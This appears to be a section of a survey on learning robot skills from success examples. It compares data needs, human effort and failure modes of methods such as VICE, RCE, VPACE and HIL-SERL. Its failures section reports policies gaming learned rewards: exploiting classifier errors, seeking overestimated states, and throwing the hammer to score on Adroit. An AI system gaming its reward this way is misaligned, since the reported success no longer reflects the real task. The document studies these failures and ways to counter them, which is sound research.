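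Versions of one method, all learning from images, have used between 10 and 50,000 success examples. These numbers come from different tasks and training algorithms, so they can't show how performance changes as examples are added.

### Why the number varies so much

One reason is how much the finished states differ. In the pushing examples, the puck can be anywhere in a square 10 centimetres across. On average, a random spot in the square is about 5 centimetres from the puck's position in a single example, about 1 centimetre from the nearest of 20 examples, and less than half a centimetre from the nearest of 200. Once the gaps are that small, more examples add little.

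Open drawers differ mainly in how far they have been pulled out. The benchmark scores that distance, so a robot that pulls the drawer to the position in its single example gets a good score without learning where "open" begins. A single example could work less well on a task with a strict success threshold.

Reaching needed five times as many examples as pushing, though it sounds easier. Eysenbach and colleagues describe only two reaching tasks, both with camera images. If the test used one of these, the learner had to work out from pictures that the gripper should be at the object, wherever the object is. One picture can't show that, because it also fits the rule "move to this spot".

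Irrelevant details are another reason. Suppose a state has many details that have nothing to do with success, and each can take one of two values with equal probability, such as a spare block lying to the left or right of centre. The chance that a given detail has the same value in all n examples is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

A learner could mistake an irrelevant detail for part of the task if the detail happens to be the same in every success example. If each detail is equally likely to take either of two values, the chance of this with 10 examples is 1 in 512. With 20 irrelevant details, the expected number that mislead the learner is 0.04. A colour picture of 84 by 84 pixels contains about 21,000 numbers, and if all of them behaved like these details, about 41 would mislead the learner. Ten more pictures would reduce the expected number to 0.04.

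This calculation suggests that pictures needn't require thousands of times more examples than coordinates, but real pixels don't vary independently. One shadow changes thousands of them at once, and pictures taken in a single afternoon all have the same light. A hundred more from that afternoon wouldn't show the learner that the light is irrelevant.

Failure examples can solve this problem with less human work. In the classifier recipe, the successes and failures come from the same steering runs, so the lighting, background and gripper look alike in both sets. The main consistent difference is whether the memory card is in its slot, so a classifier can't separate the sets by lighting. VICE gets its failures without human work, but they can include the robot's first real successes. With few success examples, the network may also learn to recognise only those exact pictures and reject everything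 else.

Labels that a person adds during training help with this. In VICE-RAQ, a "yes" adds a success that the robot reached by itself, which may look different from anything the person photographed. On the real bookshelf, the 75 answers could have added to the 80 starting success examples to make as many as 155. The starting number therefore understates the supervision, especially on hard tasks. All three simulated tasks began with ten pictures, but the program asked a question every 1,000 steps on picking and only every 10,000 on door opening.

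The table lists what people supplied for each task in the main studies. It omits the robot's own states, which several of these methods use as failure examples, because they require no human work.

| Study | Robot's input | Success examples | Failure examples | Help during training | Full demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, 2018 (VICE) | Images or coordinates | 500 to 10,000 | None | None | None |
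| VICE, as described by Singh and colleagues, 2019 | Images | Several thousand to about 50,000 | None | None | None |
| Singh and colleagues, simulation (VICE-RAQ) | Images | 10 | None | One label every 1,000 to 25,000 steps | None |
| Singh and colleagues, real arm (VICE-RAQ) | Images | 80 | None | 25 to 75 labels | None |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2020, real hand | Images | 200 | None | None | None |
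| Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021 (RCE) | Mostly coordinates | 200 | None | None | Used only as a source of the Adroit examples |
| Ablett and colleagues, 2024, simulation (VPACE) | Coordinates | 200, plus 200 per auxiliary task | None | None | Used only as a source of the Panda and Adroit examples |
| Ablett and colleagues, 2024, real arm (VPACE) | Coordinates from a printed marker | 50, plus 50 per auxiliary task | None | None | None |
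| Luo and colleagues, 2024 (HIL-SERL) | Images | 200 | 1,000 | Corrections | 20 to 30 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 (HACTS) | Images | 200 | About 1,000 | Corrections | 20 |

### Frames and separate successes

The numbers in the table count different things. In the simulated Sawyer tasks, a script drew each example at random, so 200 examples are 200 separate arrangements of the scene. Luo and colleagues describe their 1,200 pictures as roughly ten runs of the task, each lasting about 10 seconds, which is about 12 pictures per second. If the successes are spread evenly over the runs, the 200 positive pictures show about ten finished insertions, with about 20 nearly identical frames of each.

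Each set of 50 real examples for VPACE came from only a few arm positions, so most of them must be near-repeats. They may be enough for a drawer that opens along a line, but they would cover very few of the outcomes of a task that can end in many ways.

If a paper reports success with 200 frames from ten insertions, someone who arranges each finished scene separately might need far fewer than 200 examples. Conversely, replacing 200 random arrangements from a simulator with 200 frames from a few attempts could make a method look worse for reasons unrelated to its learning rule. Reporting the number of separate successes along with the number of frames would remove the ambiguity.

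### How researchers made the examples

Eysenbach and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to arrange a finished scene than to record a whole demonstration. Their benchmark doesn't test this, because nobody arranged the scenes by hand. Anyone who can write the script that places the puck in its target square can also write a sparse reward from the square's four limits:

reward = 1 if 0.05 < x < 0.15 and 0.80 < y < 0.90, otherwise 0

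where x and y are the puck's position in metres. In simulation, then, the examples took about as much knowledge of the task as the sparse reward, and about as much programming. The saving appears only when the robot can't read the puck's position and a person can see it.

The Adroit examples were final states taken from human demonstrations, so an operator first had to complete the whole task with a simulated hand. The examples therefore took at least as much human work as the demonstrations.

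The simulated Panda examples came from expert policies that had learned from dense rewards. This is a reasonable way to test a learning algorithm, because every method gets the same data. But a person with a new task doesn't have an expert policy to sample from.

Auxiliary tasks require additional examples, and the number depends on how much the main tasks can share. On the simulated Panda, all the main tasks use the same observations, so they can share reach, grasp and lift examples. Half of the release examples are specific to each main task. The first task needs 1,000 examples, while another may need only about 300 new ones, with 200 for the main task and 100 for release. The Sawyer and Adroit tasks each describe their states differently, so each needs its own reach and grasp examples, for a total of 600 per task. The same applies to the real drawer and door.

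### Minutes spent on examples, demonstrations and rewards

Few studies report how long a person took to prepare the examples. Ablett and colleagues needed less than a minute for the real Panda's main and auxiliary examples. If the program recorded five readings per second, the rate at which the robot acts, the 150 examples for one task would take 30 seconds, which is consistent with someone holding the gripper still in a few places. Luo and colleagues took about five minutes for 1,200 pictures, or a quarter of a second each. Zhu and colleagues took under an hour for 200 pictures, or under 18 seconds each.

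The times range from a fraction of a second to 18 seconds partly because some are per frame and others are per separate success. They also depend on the object, since moving a gripper to a drawer handle is quicker than arranging beads on a rod or draping a cloth again for every picture.

The closest estimate of how long full demonstrations take to collect comes from the same HIL-SERL project. The ten runs that supplied the classifier's pictures contain about 100 seconds of movement but took five minutes, or about 30 seconds each including setup. Hu and colleagues also reported 30 seconds per demonstration for their robot hand in 2023. At that rate, HIL-SERL's 20 to 30 demonstrations would take another 10 to 15 minutes, two or three times as long as the classifier's pictures.

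This comparison favors success examples less than it seems to, because the operator took the pictures of success by steering the robot through the task. Someone who can't insert a memory card by remote control couldn't have taken them that way. They could instead place the card in the slot by hand and photograph it, but the gripper would then be missing from the pictures or in the wrong place.

Demonstrations also need equipment. The replica arm in HACTS is a cheap example, with parts costing $247 in total. Xu and colleagues designed it around one model of robot, so a different robot needs a replica with different proportions.

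However, operators may not have to complete the task. Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*, asked an operator to guide a simulated arm with a virtual-reality controller. The arm had to reach a cube without hitting a box. They compared their method, which trains one policy to copy the demonstrations and a separate one by reinforcement learning, with two methods that train a single policy to do both.

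With complete demonstrations, their method learned the task with all six seeds, while each of the other two learned it with at most one. With demonstrations that never reached the cube, their method still averaged between 83% and 100% success in the final tests, compared with 0% to 17% for the other two. Unfinished demonstrations were therefore useful when the learner could depart from them.

This worked because a hand-written reward defined success. The simulator used that reward to score every step of the operator's movements, so the recordings only had to suggest where to explore. Success examples could in principle define the goal instead, much as they do in HIL-SERL, which also uses incomplete demonstrations, in the form of short corrections. Sun and colleagues didn't test that. They recorded the effort and workload of collecting demonstrations, which few studies in this field do, but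 not of collecting success examples.

Their system also shows how much work a hand-written reward can take outside a simulator. To locate the cube and the box, Sun and colleagues trained an object detector on 400 pictures of the workspace, combined it with a depth camera, and calibrated the result against the four corners of a taped area. Moving or tilting the camera means redoing the calibration.

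The 400 pictures are a third as many as HIL-SERL's classifier used. But an object detector learns from boxes drawn around each object, and drawing a box takes longer than clicking a button when the task is done. The detector can also support rewards for other tasks with the same objects, while each new task needs its own success classifier. Which approach takes less human work depends on how many tasks the robot will learn in one workspace.

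None of the studies in the table timed the same people preparing examples, recording demonstrations and writing a reward for one task. Their claims that examples are easier to provide are plausible and consistent with the measured times, but those times come from different robots, tasks and operators. The people doing the work were also usually the researchers. Inexperience would probably slow a newcomer more in steering an arm or debugging a reward than in taking pictures, so the studies may understate the advantage of examples for newcomers, who would benefit most.

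### Resets, questions and supervision

After the data is prepared, a person or a machine still has to return the scene to its starting state during training, and some methods also need a person to answer questions or correct the robot. The table compares the work of data preparation and training for one task from each system.

| System and task | Data prepared beforehand | Robot time | Human work during training |
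|---|---|---|---|
| VICE-RAQ, place book | 80 pictures | 3 hours | 75 answers, and resets by hand |
| VICE with disturbances, valve or beads | 200 pictures, under an hour | About 5 or 17 hours | None |
| VPACE, open drawer | 150 examples, under a minute | 100 minutes | About 17 minutes of resets, if done by hand |
| HIL-SERL, insert memory card | 1,200 pictures in about 5 minutes, and 20 to 30 demonstrations | 90 minutes | Supervision, corrections and regrasping |
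| HACTS, close bin | About 1,200 pictures and 20 demonstrations | 45 minutes, after 10 minutes of copying | Corrections |

With VICE-RAQ, a person answered yes-or-no questions about 0.2% to 0.4% of the steps the robot took. If each answer takes 10 seconds, all 75 for the bookshelf task take less than 13 minutes. But the questions came at regular intervals, on average every 2.4 minutes on the bookshelf task, 3.6 minutes on the mug task and 4.8 minutes on the cloth task. That is too often to leave the robot alone, although the person already had to be there to reset the scene.

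Singh and colleagues contrast their 25 to 75 labels with the roughly 1,000 comparisons used in an earlier method by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compare pairs of the robot's attempts. The earlier method used that many even in simulation and with coordinates instead of images. It also needed tens of millions of steps, compared with tens of thousands on the real arm. The two projects didn't share any tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain part of these gaps. Singh and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no questions might be easier because every attempt may be equally bad early in training, which leaves a person no basis for preferring one.

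VPACE's real arm acts five times per second, so 5,000 steps should take just under 17 minutes, but the reported time was about 20. Ablett and colleagues attribute the extra time to resetting the scene, which they did after 1,000 steps or after a collision. They chose such long episodes to limit the number of resets. The extra time adds up to about 17 minutes over the 25,000 steps it took to learn the drawer and about 33 minutes over the door's 50,000. The researchers also spent time testing each policy, and someone needs to be nearby in case the robot collides with the door.

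In HIL-SERL, sometimes a programmed movement resets the task and sometimes the operator does. On the USB task, for example, the operator can put the cable back by hand. The operator also periodically returns parts such as the memory card to a fixture, so that the gripper picks them up slightly differently and the policy learns to handle the variation.

Training on the memory card task takes 90 minutes of the operator's attention, because the operator also supervises the robot throughout. Before that, the classifier's pictures take about 5 minutes and the demonstrations perhaps 12, so the success examples account for about 5% of the total. Fewer corrections would save effort, but the operator would still have to be there. A shorter training run or automatic resets would save more time.

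Zhu and colleagues went furthest in removing people from training, since their robot hand practised without resets, queries or corrections. Taking the pictures required up to an hour, far longer than the minute Ablett and colleagues spent on their examples. But if a person had to stay with the drawer robot for all 100 minutes, the drawer took more human time than the valve or the beads.

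## Documented failures of example-based methods

When a robot hand practises alone for 17 hours, its score can keep rising while it learns the wrong behaviour, with nobody there to notice. Some of these failures come from the success examples or how a method uses them, while others can affect any robot that learns by trial and error. They are separate from the exploration problem, in which the robot never reaches a first success.

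### Why a policy finds the classifier's mistakes

In classifier exploitation, a policy reaches states that the success classifier wrongly scores as successes. Training makes this likely because it searches for high-scoring states. A classifier that wrongly accepts one failure picture in 1,000 would make few errors on a small random sample of pictures. But a robot that sees 25,000 pictures during training will meet about 25 such errors, and the learning algorithm will then steer it back to them.

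A false success can also be easier to reach than a real one. Suppose the gripper's shadow on a closed drawer makes the classifier label it open. The robot can cast that shadow after 10 steps but needs 100 steps to open the drawer. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 has a discounted value at the start of 0.90 for casting the shadow and 0.37 for opening the drawer, so a policy that maximises discounted reward will leave the drawer shut.

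The results for frozen classifiers fit this explanation but don't prove it. Their 0% success on three real tasks in 2019 could also mean that the robot learned nothing useful. The 2018 result with a simulated four-legged robot is more suggestive, because under one version of the objective the robot finished further from the goal than it had started. The classifier's errors may have led it there, although a robot that walks badly could also drift away from the goal.

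### Adversarial negatives and human labels

VICE counters exploitation by using the states that the current policy visits as failure examples. These are called adversarial negatives because the classifier trains against the policy's latest behaviour. If the training data contain equal numbers of success examples and robot states, a perfect classifier gives state s the score

score(s) = p(s | success) / (p(s | success) + pπ(s))

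where p(s | success) is the share of success examples in state s and pπ(s) is the share of robot states there. The shadow on the closed drawer never appears among the examples, so its score drops to 0 once the robot has visited it.

Adversarial negatives remove false successes, but the same formula also lowers the scores of real ones, which weakens their reward. If 1% of the examples show the drawer open by 20 centimetres, that state scores 1 before the robot reaches it, 0.5 when the robot spends 1% of its time there, and 0.09 when the robot spends 10% of its time there. The robot also has to visit a false success before the classifier can learn to reject it.

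Human labels reduce the damage to real successes. In VICE-RAQ, a "yes" from a person raises p(s | success) for that state, but the person labels very few of the states the robot visits.

A more drastic remedy is to drop the classifier, as SQIL does, which removes the misleading learned rewards that Ablett and colleagues warn about. But SQIL still learns a Q-function, which can assign similarly wrong values to states.

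### Pictures of known mistakes

HIL-SERL trains its classifier before the robot starts practising, so the operator has to prevent exploitation in advance. For some tasks, the operator recorded extra false positives (failures the classifier accepted) and false negatives (successes it rejected). Luo and colleagues publish sample pictures only for the memory card task. They don't explain what fooled the classifier or how many extra pictures they needed.

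Luo and colleagues' description of the task suggests some likely cases. The card might sit at the mouth of the slot without going in, or tilt in the gripper, and either could look much like a finished insertion. Extra pictures can correct mistakes like these only once a person has noticed or predicted them, which may not happen if a mistake appears only when the afternoon light changes. Luo and colleagues also didn't compare classifiers with and without the extra pictures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

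The choice of camera may also matter. The memory-card classifier uses two wrist cameras, whereas the classifier for plugging in the USB cable uses a single side camera. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so the policy can change what the classifier sees. A fixed camera gives the policy less control over the view, although the arm can still block it. Luo and colleagues don't say they chose the cameras for this reason, and they didn't test whether it matters.

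The reported classifier accuracies are between 95% and 99%, but accuracy doesn't show how often a robot gets a false reward, which is the only kind of classifier error it can exploit. Suppose a test set has the usual mix of 200 successes and 1,000 failures. A classifier that rejected every picture would be 83% accurate. One with 97% accuracy makes 36 errors, which could mean that it accepts 3.6% of the failures or rejects 18% of the successes.

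Even a low rate of false positives could produce false rewards in many attempts. The memory-card robot acts ten times per second for up to 100 steps. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of failure pictures and the errors were independent, 63% of failed 100-step attempts would include at least one false reward. Real errors aren't independent, since neighbouring pictures look alike. They would probably be concentrated in a few situations, so fewer attempts would include one, but the policy could learn to return to those situations for the reward.

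No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often false rewards occur during training. The closest figure is from Huang and colleagues, whose 2025 classifiers for a robot hand were 95% to 99% accurate. That accuracy was measured on labelled pictures, so it has the same limits.

HIL-SERL reports one check on the final result that doesn't depend on a classifier. After the researchers chained the four motherboard policies together, the assembled computer started up. This is good evidence that the policies did the real task, but it doesn't show how many false rewards the robot received during training.

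### Values above the value of success

No state should have a higher value than a success example, because success examples show the finished task. Ablett and colleagues found that learned value estimates could exceed this limit when they added auxiliary tasks to SQIL.

Their version of SQIL gives a reward of 1 to each success example and −1 to each of the robot's own steps, and multiplies both by 0.1. With γ = 0.99, true values must lie between −10 and 10. Early in training, the estimates are far from correct. Suppose the average estimate for the success examples is 4, but the network gives 6 to an unfamiliar state. The target for the step before it is then

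−0.1 + 0.99 × 6 = 5.84

which is also above the value of a finished task. The error moves back one step at a time, and the policy learns to head for the unfamiliar state.

A robot can correct an overestimate of a state's value by visiting the state and finding that it doesn't lead to success. Auxiliary tasks appear to make this harder. The reaching, grasping and lifting policies fill the replay buffer with a wide range of states, and the main task's Q-function has to estimate what the main policy would achieve from each of them. Many of these estimates are for actions the robot has never tried in those states.

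VPACE limits this error with the penalty described earlier, which adds λ times the squared excess to the loss when an estimate is above Qmax (the average estimated value of the success examples) or below Qmin (−10 here). In the example, Qmax is 4, so an estimate of 6 adds 10 × (6 − 4)² = 40 to the loss at the researchers' setting of λ = 10. For the step before the unfamiliar state, the penalty lowers the estimate that minimizes the loss from its target of 5.84 to (5.84 + 10 × 4)/11, or about 4.17, so the error almost disappears before it can spread.

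Qmax is a learned estimate, so it can jump from one training batch to the next. VPACE takes the median of the last 50 averages so that a single unusual batch has little effect. Results were about the same with λ at 1, 10 or 100.

### Grasping both blocks

Ablett and colleagues examined the overestimates in partly trained policies, saved after 300,000 environment steps on Unstack-Stack and Insert, two of the hardest Panda tasks. They ran each policy for one episode and subtracted the average value of the success examples from the estimated value at every step. This difference should never be above zero. It was above zero without the penalty and stayed below zero with it.

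The policies sought out the states with excessive values and reached them instead of the goal. In some of these states, the gripper held both blocks at once, and in others the robot had almost inserted the wrong block. The network may have assigned them such high values because they resemble parts of a finished task, since the blocks also touch in a finished stack and a block also enters the slot in a correct insertion.

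One episode per saved policy is enough to show that the estimates exceeded the limit, but not how often a robot ends up holding both blocks. The training curves are better evidence that the problem mattered, because performance without the penalty was unstable on four Panda tasks and on the modified hammer task.

On many Adroit hand tasks, estimates went far above the limit, yet some policies trained without the penalty still performed reasonably well. Ablett and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a policy can get a high return on those tasks without ending in a state that matches the success examples.

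The VPACE paper also reports tests of two existing ways to control value estimates. One penalises all large values, and the other, conservative Q-learning, lowers the values of actions that are missing from the robot's data. Neither ever completed the tasks in that comparison. The researchers suspect that the first fails because it also lowers correct values, and that conservative Q-learning fails because it doesn't limit how large values can get. VPACE's penalty has the advantage that the examples determine which values are too high.

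### Predictions that aren't probabilities

Value estimates can be wrong even when they stay below the ceiling. For example, Eysenbach and colleagues found that RCE's predictions were poorly calibrated.

One way to look for errors is to work backwards from two successive predictions to the reward they imply:

r = C/(1 − C) − γ · C′/(1 − C′)

If C is the classifier's output now and C′ is its output one step later, the implied reward is C/(1 − C) − γC′/(1 − C′). With γ = 0.99, C = 0.40 and C′ = 0.45, this is 0.667 − 0.99 × 0.818, or about −0.14. In RCE's theory, the reward at this γ can only lie between 0 and 0.01, so the two predictions contradict each other unless the robot's step was unusually lucky.

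Eysenbach and colleagues found no benefit from pushing these implied rewards towards zero or into the range from 0 to 1. Rescaling the training targets to lie between 0 and 1 made performance much worse. Initializing the classifier to predict high values everywhere, to encourage exploration, didn't help either.

A policy can work despite these errors because it only needs the better action to get the higher score. If two actions have true success chances of 60% and 50%, predictions of 20% and 10% lead to the same choice. But those predictions would be a poor guide to whether the robot was likely to succeed, or when a person should take over.

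Calibration matters more when the reward depends on whether a classifier's score passes a cut-off. If only 60% of the pictures that score around 0.85 show real successes, then with a cut-off of 0.85, four in ten rewards for those pictures are false. Raising the cut-off removes some false rewards but also rejects more real successes.

### Learning from images

In the 2021 benchmark, RCE and the competing methods all failed on image versions of the seven main tasks. The methods used an image encoder with random weights, which often worked better than a trained one.

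This is surprising, because a trained encoder could learn to pick out the puck and the gripper, while a random one transforms the image in a fixed, arbitrary way. The encoder may have had little reliable information to learn from. In RCE, most training targets come from the classifier's own predictions, and the success examples have a weight of only 0.01 when γ = 0.99. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this weight reduces the effective batch size. But when they tried batches with fewer examples and more robot steps, reweighted to keep the overall loss the same, they saw little effect, so batch size alone probably doesn't explain the problem.

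Pretrained encoders, which learn to process images before the robot starts training, are another option. HIL-SERL uses one for both its policy and its success classifier. Luo and colleagues credit pretraining with more stable learning and more efficient exploration, but they didn't test their system without it. The robot also had demonstrations and corrections, which help with stability and exploration too.

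A pretrained encoder doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since HIL-SERL's success fell to 0% without demonstrations and corrections, presumably with the same encoder. But HIL-SERL's reward and training differ from those of RCE and VPACE, so this result doesn't settle whether a pretrained encoder would help them.

Nobody appears to have rerun the failed RCE tasks with a pretrained encoder. There is reason to expect some improvement, because learning from images does not generally prevent robots from learning from examples or learning values. VICE-RAQ learned three real tasks from images in 2019, and in 2026 robots learned many Meta-World tasks from images when they had a dense reward. But the 2021 failures remain the only direct result for RCE on those tasks.

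### High scores for bad behaviour

VPACE policies earned high returns on the original Adroit tasks by throwing the hammer and hitting the door handle without grasping it.

This was possible because each action specified an absolute position for the hand, so the policy could output a distant position and cause a sudden, violent movement. The modified versions use small position changes instead. For relocation, the researchers also defined rotations around the palm instead of the elbow and removed the joint positions from the robot's input, to make the task learnable and the movements more skilful.

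Success examples can't rule out driving the nail by throwing the hammer, because they don't show how the nail went in. If they all show the hammer in the hand, they might discourage throwing, since a state with the hammer on the floor would match them poorly. The Adroit examples probably do show the hammer in the hand, because they came from human demonstrations. The policy still threw the hammer, which is consistent with the suggestion that a policy can get a high return without matching the examples.

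This failure can't be detected from the return alone, but it is obvious on video, and a limit on speed or contact force would catch it automatically.

### Several kinds of success

The tests of VPACE didn't cover success examples that fall into separate groups, such as a book in either of two slots.

SQIL's fixed rewards suggest one possible problem. A state that appears in both datasets gets an average of the two rewards, weighted by how often it appears in each. Suppose half the examples show a book in the left slot and half show it in the right slot. The robot has learned to use the left slot and spends a quarter of its time there. Before scaling, the average reward is

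left slot: (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × −1) / (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.33
right slot: 1

The right slot now looks three times as good, although both are equally successful. The robot might switch to the right slot, lower its reward in turn, and switch back, or it might learn to use both without difficulty. In the two-dimensional test of RCE, collecting new data with the latest policy had a similar effect, and the final policy visited both groups of success states.

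A robot can still learn when its success examples fall into separate groups. VICE-RAQ learned the real bookshelf task from pictures of books in different slots. VICE alone did worse on that task, but the experiment doesn't show whether the separate slots caused its failures.

### What one frame can't show

For some tasks, a single picture doesn't show whether the robot succeeded. In Luo and colleagues' Jenga task, the robot must whip a block out of a tower without knocking the tower over. A picture taken just after the block leaves could show a tower that is about to fall. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by running every attempt for its full two seconds and having a person judge the result at the end.

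The pan-flipping task has a milder version of this problem. An attempt succeeds if the object turns over and stays in the pan. One picture can show this only if the object's two sides look different and it always starts with the same side up. Otherwise the classifier would also need a picture from the start of the attempt. Luo and colleagues' classifier used a single wrist camera and was 97% accurate, so one frame was evidently enough in their setup.

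Other details may be too small to see or may not be visible. If the cropped view of a memory slot is 6 centimetres wide and 128 pixels across, each pixel covers about half a millimetre, so a card that stops slightly short could look fully inserted. HIL-SERL's policy for this task receives force readings as well as pictures, but its classifier receives only pictures. Adding force readings to the classifier might help it detect whether a part is properly seated.

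The gripper can also hide the object from the camera. In one of RCE's image tasks, clearing an object off a table, the success examples showed an empty table, and a gripper covering the object would produce a similar image. Eysenbach and colleagues scored the policies by the object's true position, so hiding it would not have counted as success in the evaluation. It could still have led the classifier to give a high prediction during training, though they don't report that this happened.

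Adding recent history partly solves this problem. The simulated Panda's states include the speed of each block, so an example of a block resting in the right place differs from one of a block falling through it. When a robot learns from pictures, several successive frames can provide the same information. This is enough for movement over a fraction of a second, but a task such as stirring a pot for two minutes would require a longer memory or a counter.

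### Failures that other methods share

Hand-written rewards and full demonstrations avoid only some of these failures. The table separates copying a demonstration, which needs no reward or value estimates, from using demonstrations in reinforcement learning.

| Failure | Hand-written reward | Copying demonstrations | Demonstrations with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a false success | Possible if the code has a loophole | Avoided | Possible if the reward is learned or has a loophole |
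| Values that are too high | Shared | Avoided | Shared |
| Difficulty learning from images | Probably shared | Partly shared | Probably shared |
| Exploiting the simulator | Shared | Unlikely if the person doesn't do it | Possible |
| Several kinds of success | Avoided if the code accepts them all | Possible when the routes differ | Depends on the reward |
| Success that one frame can't show | Avoided if the program tracks what happened | Partly avoided | Depends on the reward |

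The simulator exploits are the clearest failure that example-based methods share with hand-written rewards. Throwing the hammer earned return under the task's own hand-written reward, so a robot trained directly on that reward would have had the same incentive. A programmer could add a penalty for letting go of the hammer, but would first have to notice or expect the throwing.

Long human corrections can also cause value overestimation in HIL-SERL, which doesn't rely on success examples alone. A sparse reward gives an exact upper limit, since a robot that earns at most 1 per step can't have a true value above 1/(1 − γ). VPACE uses success examples to set a limit that depends on the network's current estimates. Early in training, this limit can be much lower than the theoretical maximum, so it catches errors that the maximum would allow.

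Demonstrations can also show different ways of doing the same task. If half of them go left around an obstacle and half go right, a simple copying policy may average the actions and drive into it. Luo and colleagues checked whether this explained the poor results of copying on their tasks by training Diffusion Policy, an imitation method that can represent several different ways of acting. With 200 demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 27% of memory-card trials and 56% of pan flips. They report both 18% and 28% for the dashboard panel. These rates are far below HIL-SERL's 100%, so conflicting routes in the demonstrations were probably not the main difficulty. Luo and colleagues think the card and dashboard tasks instead require the robot to keep correcting small errors as it moves, which copying a fixed set of recordings does little to teach.
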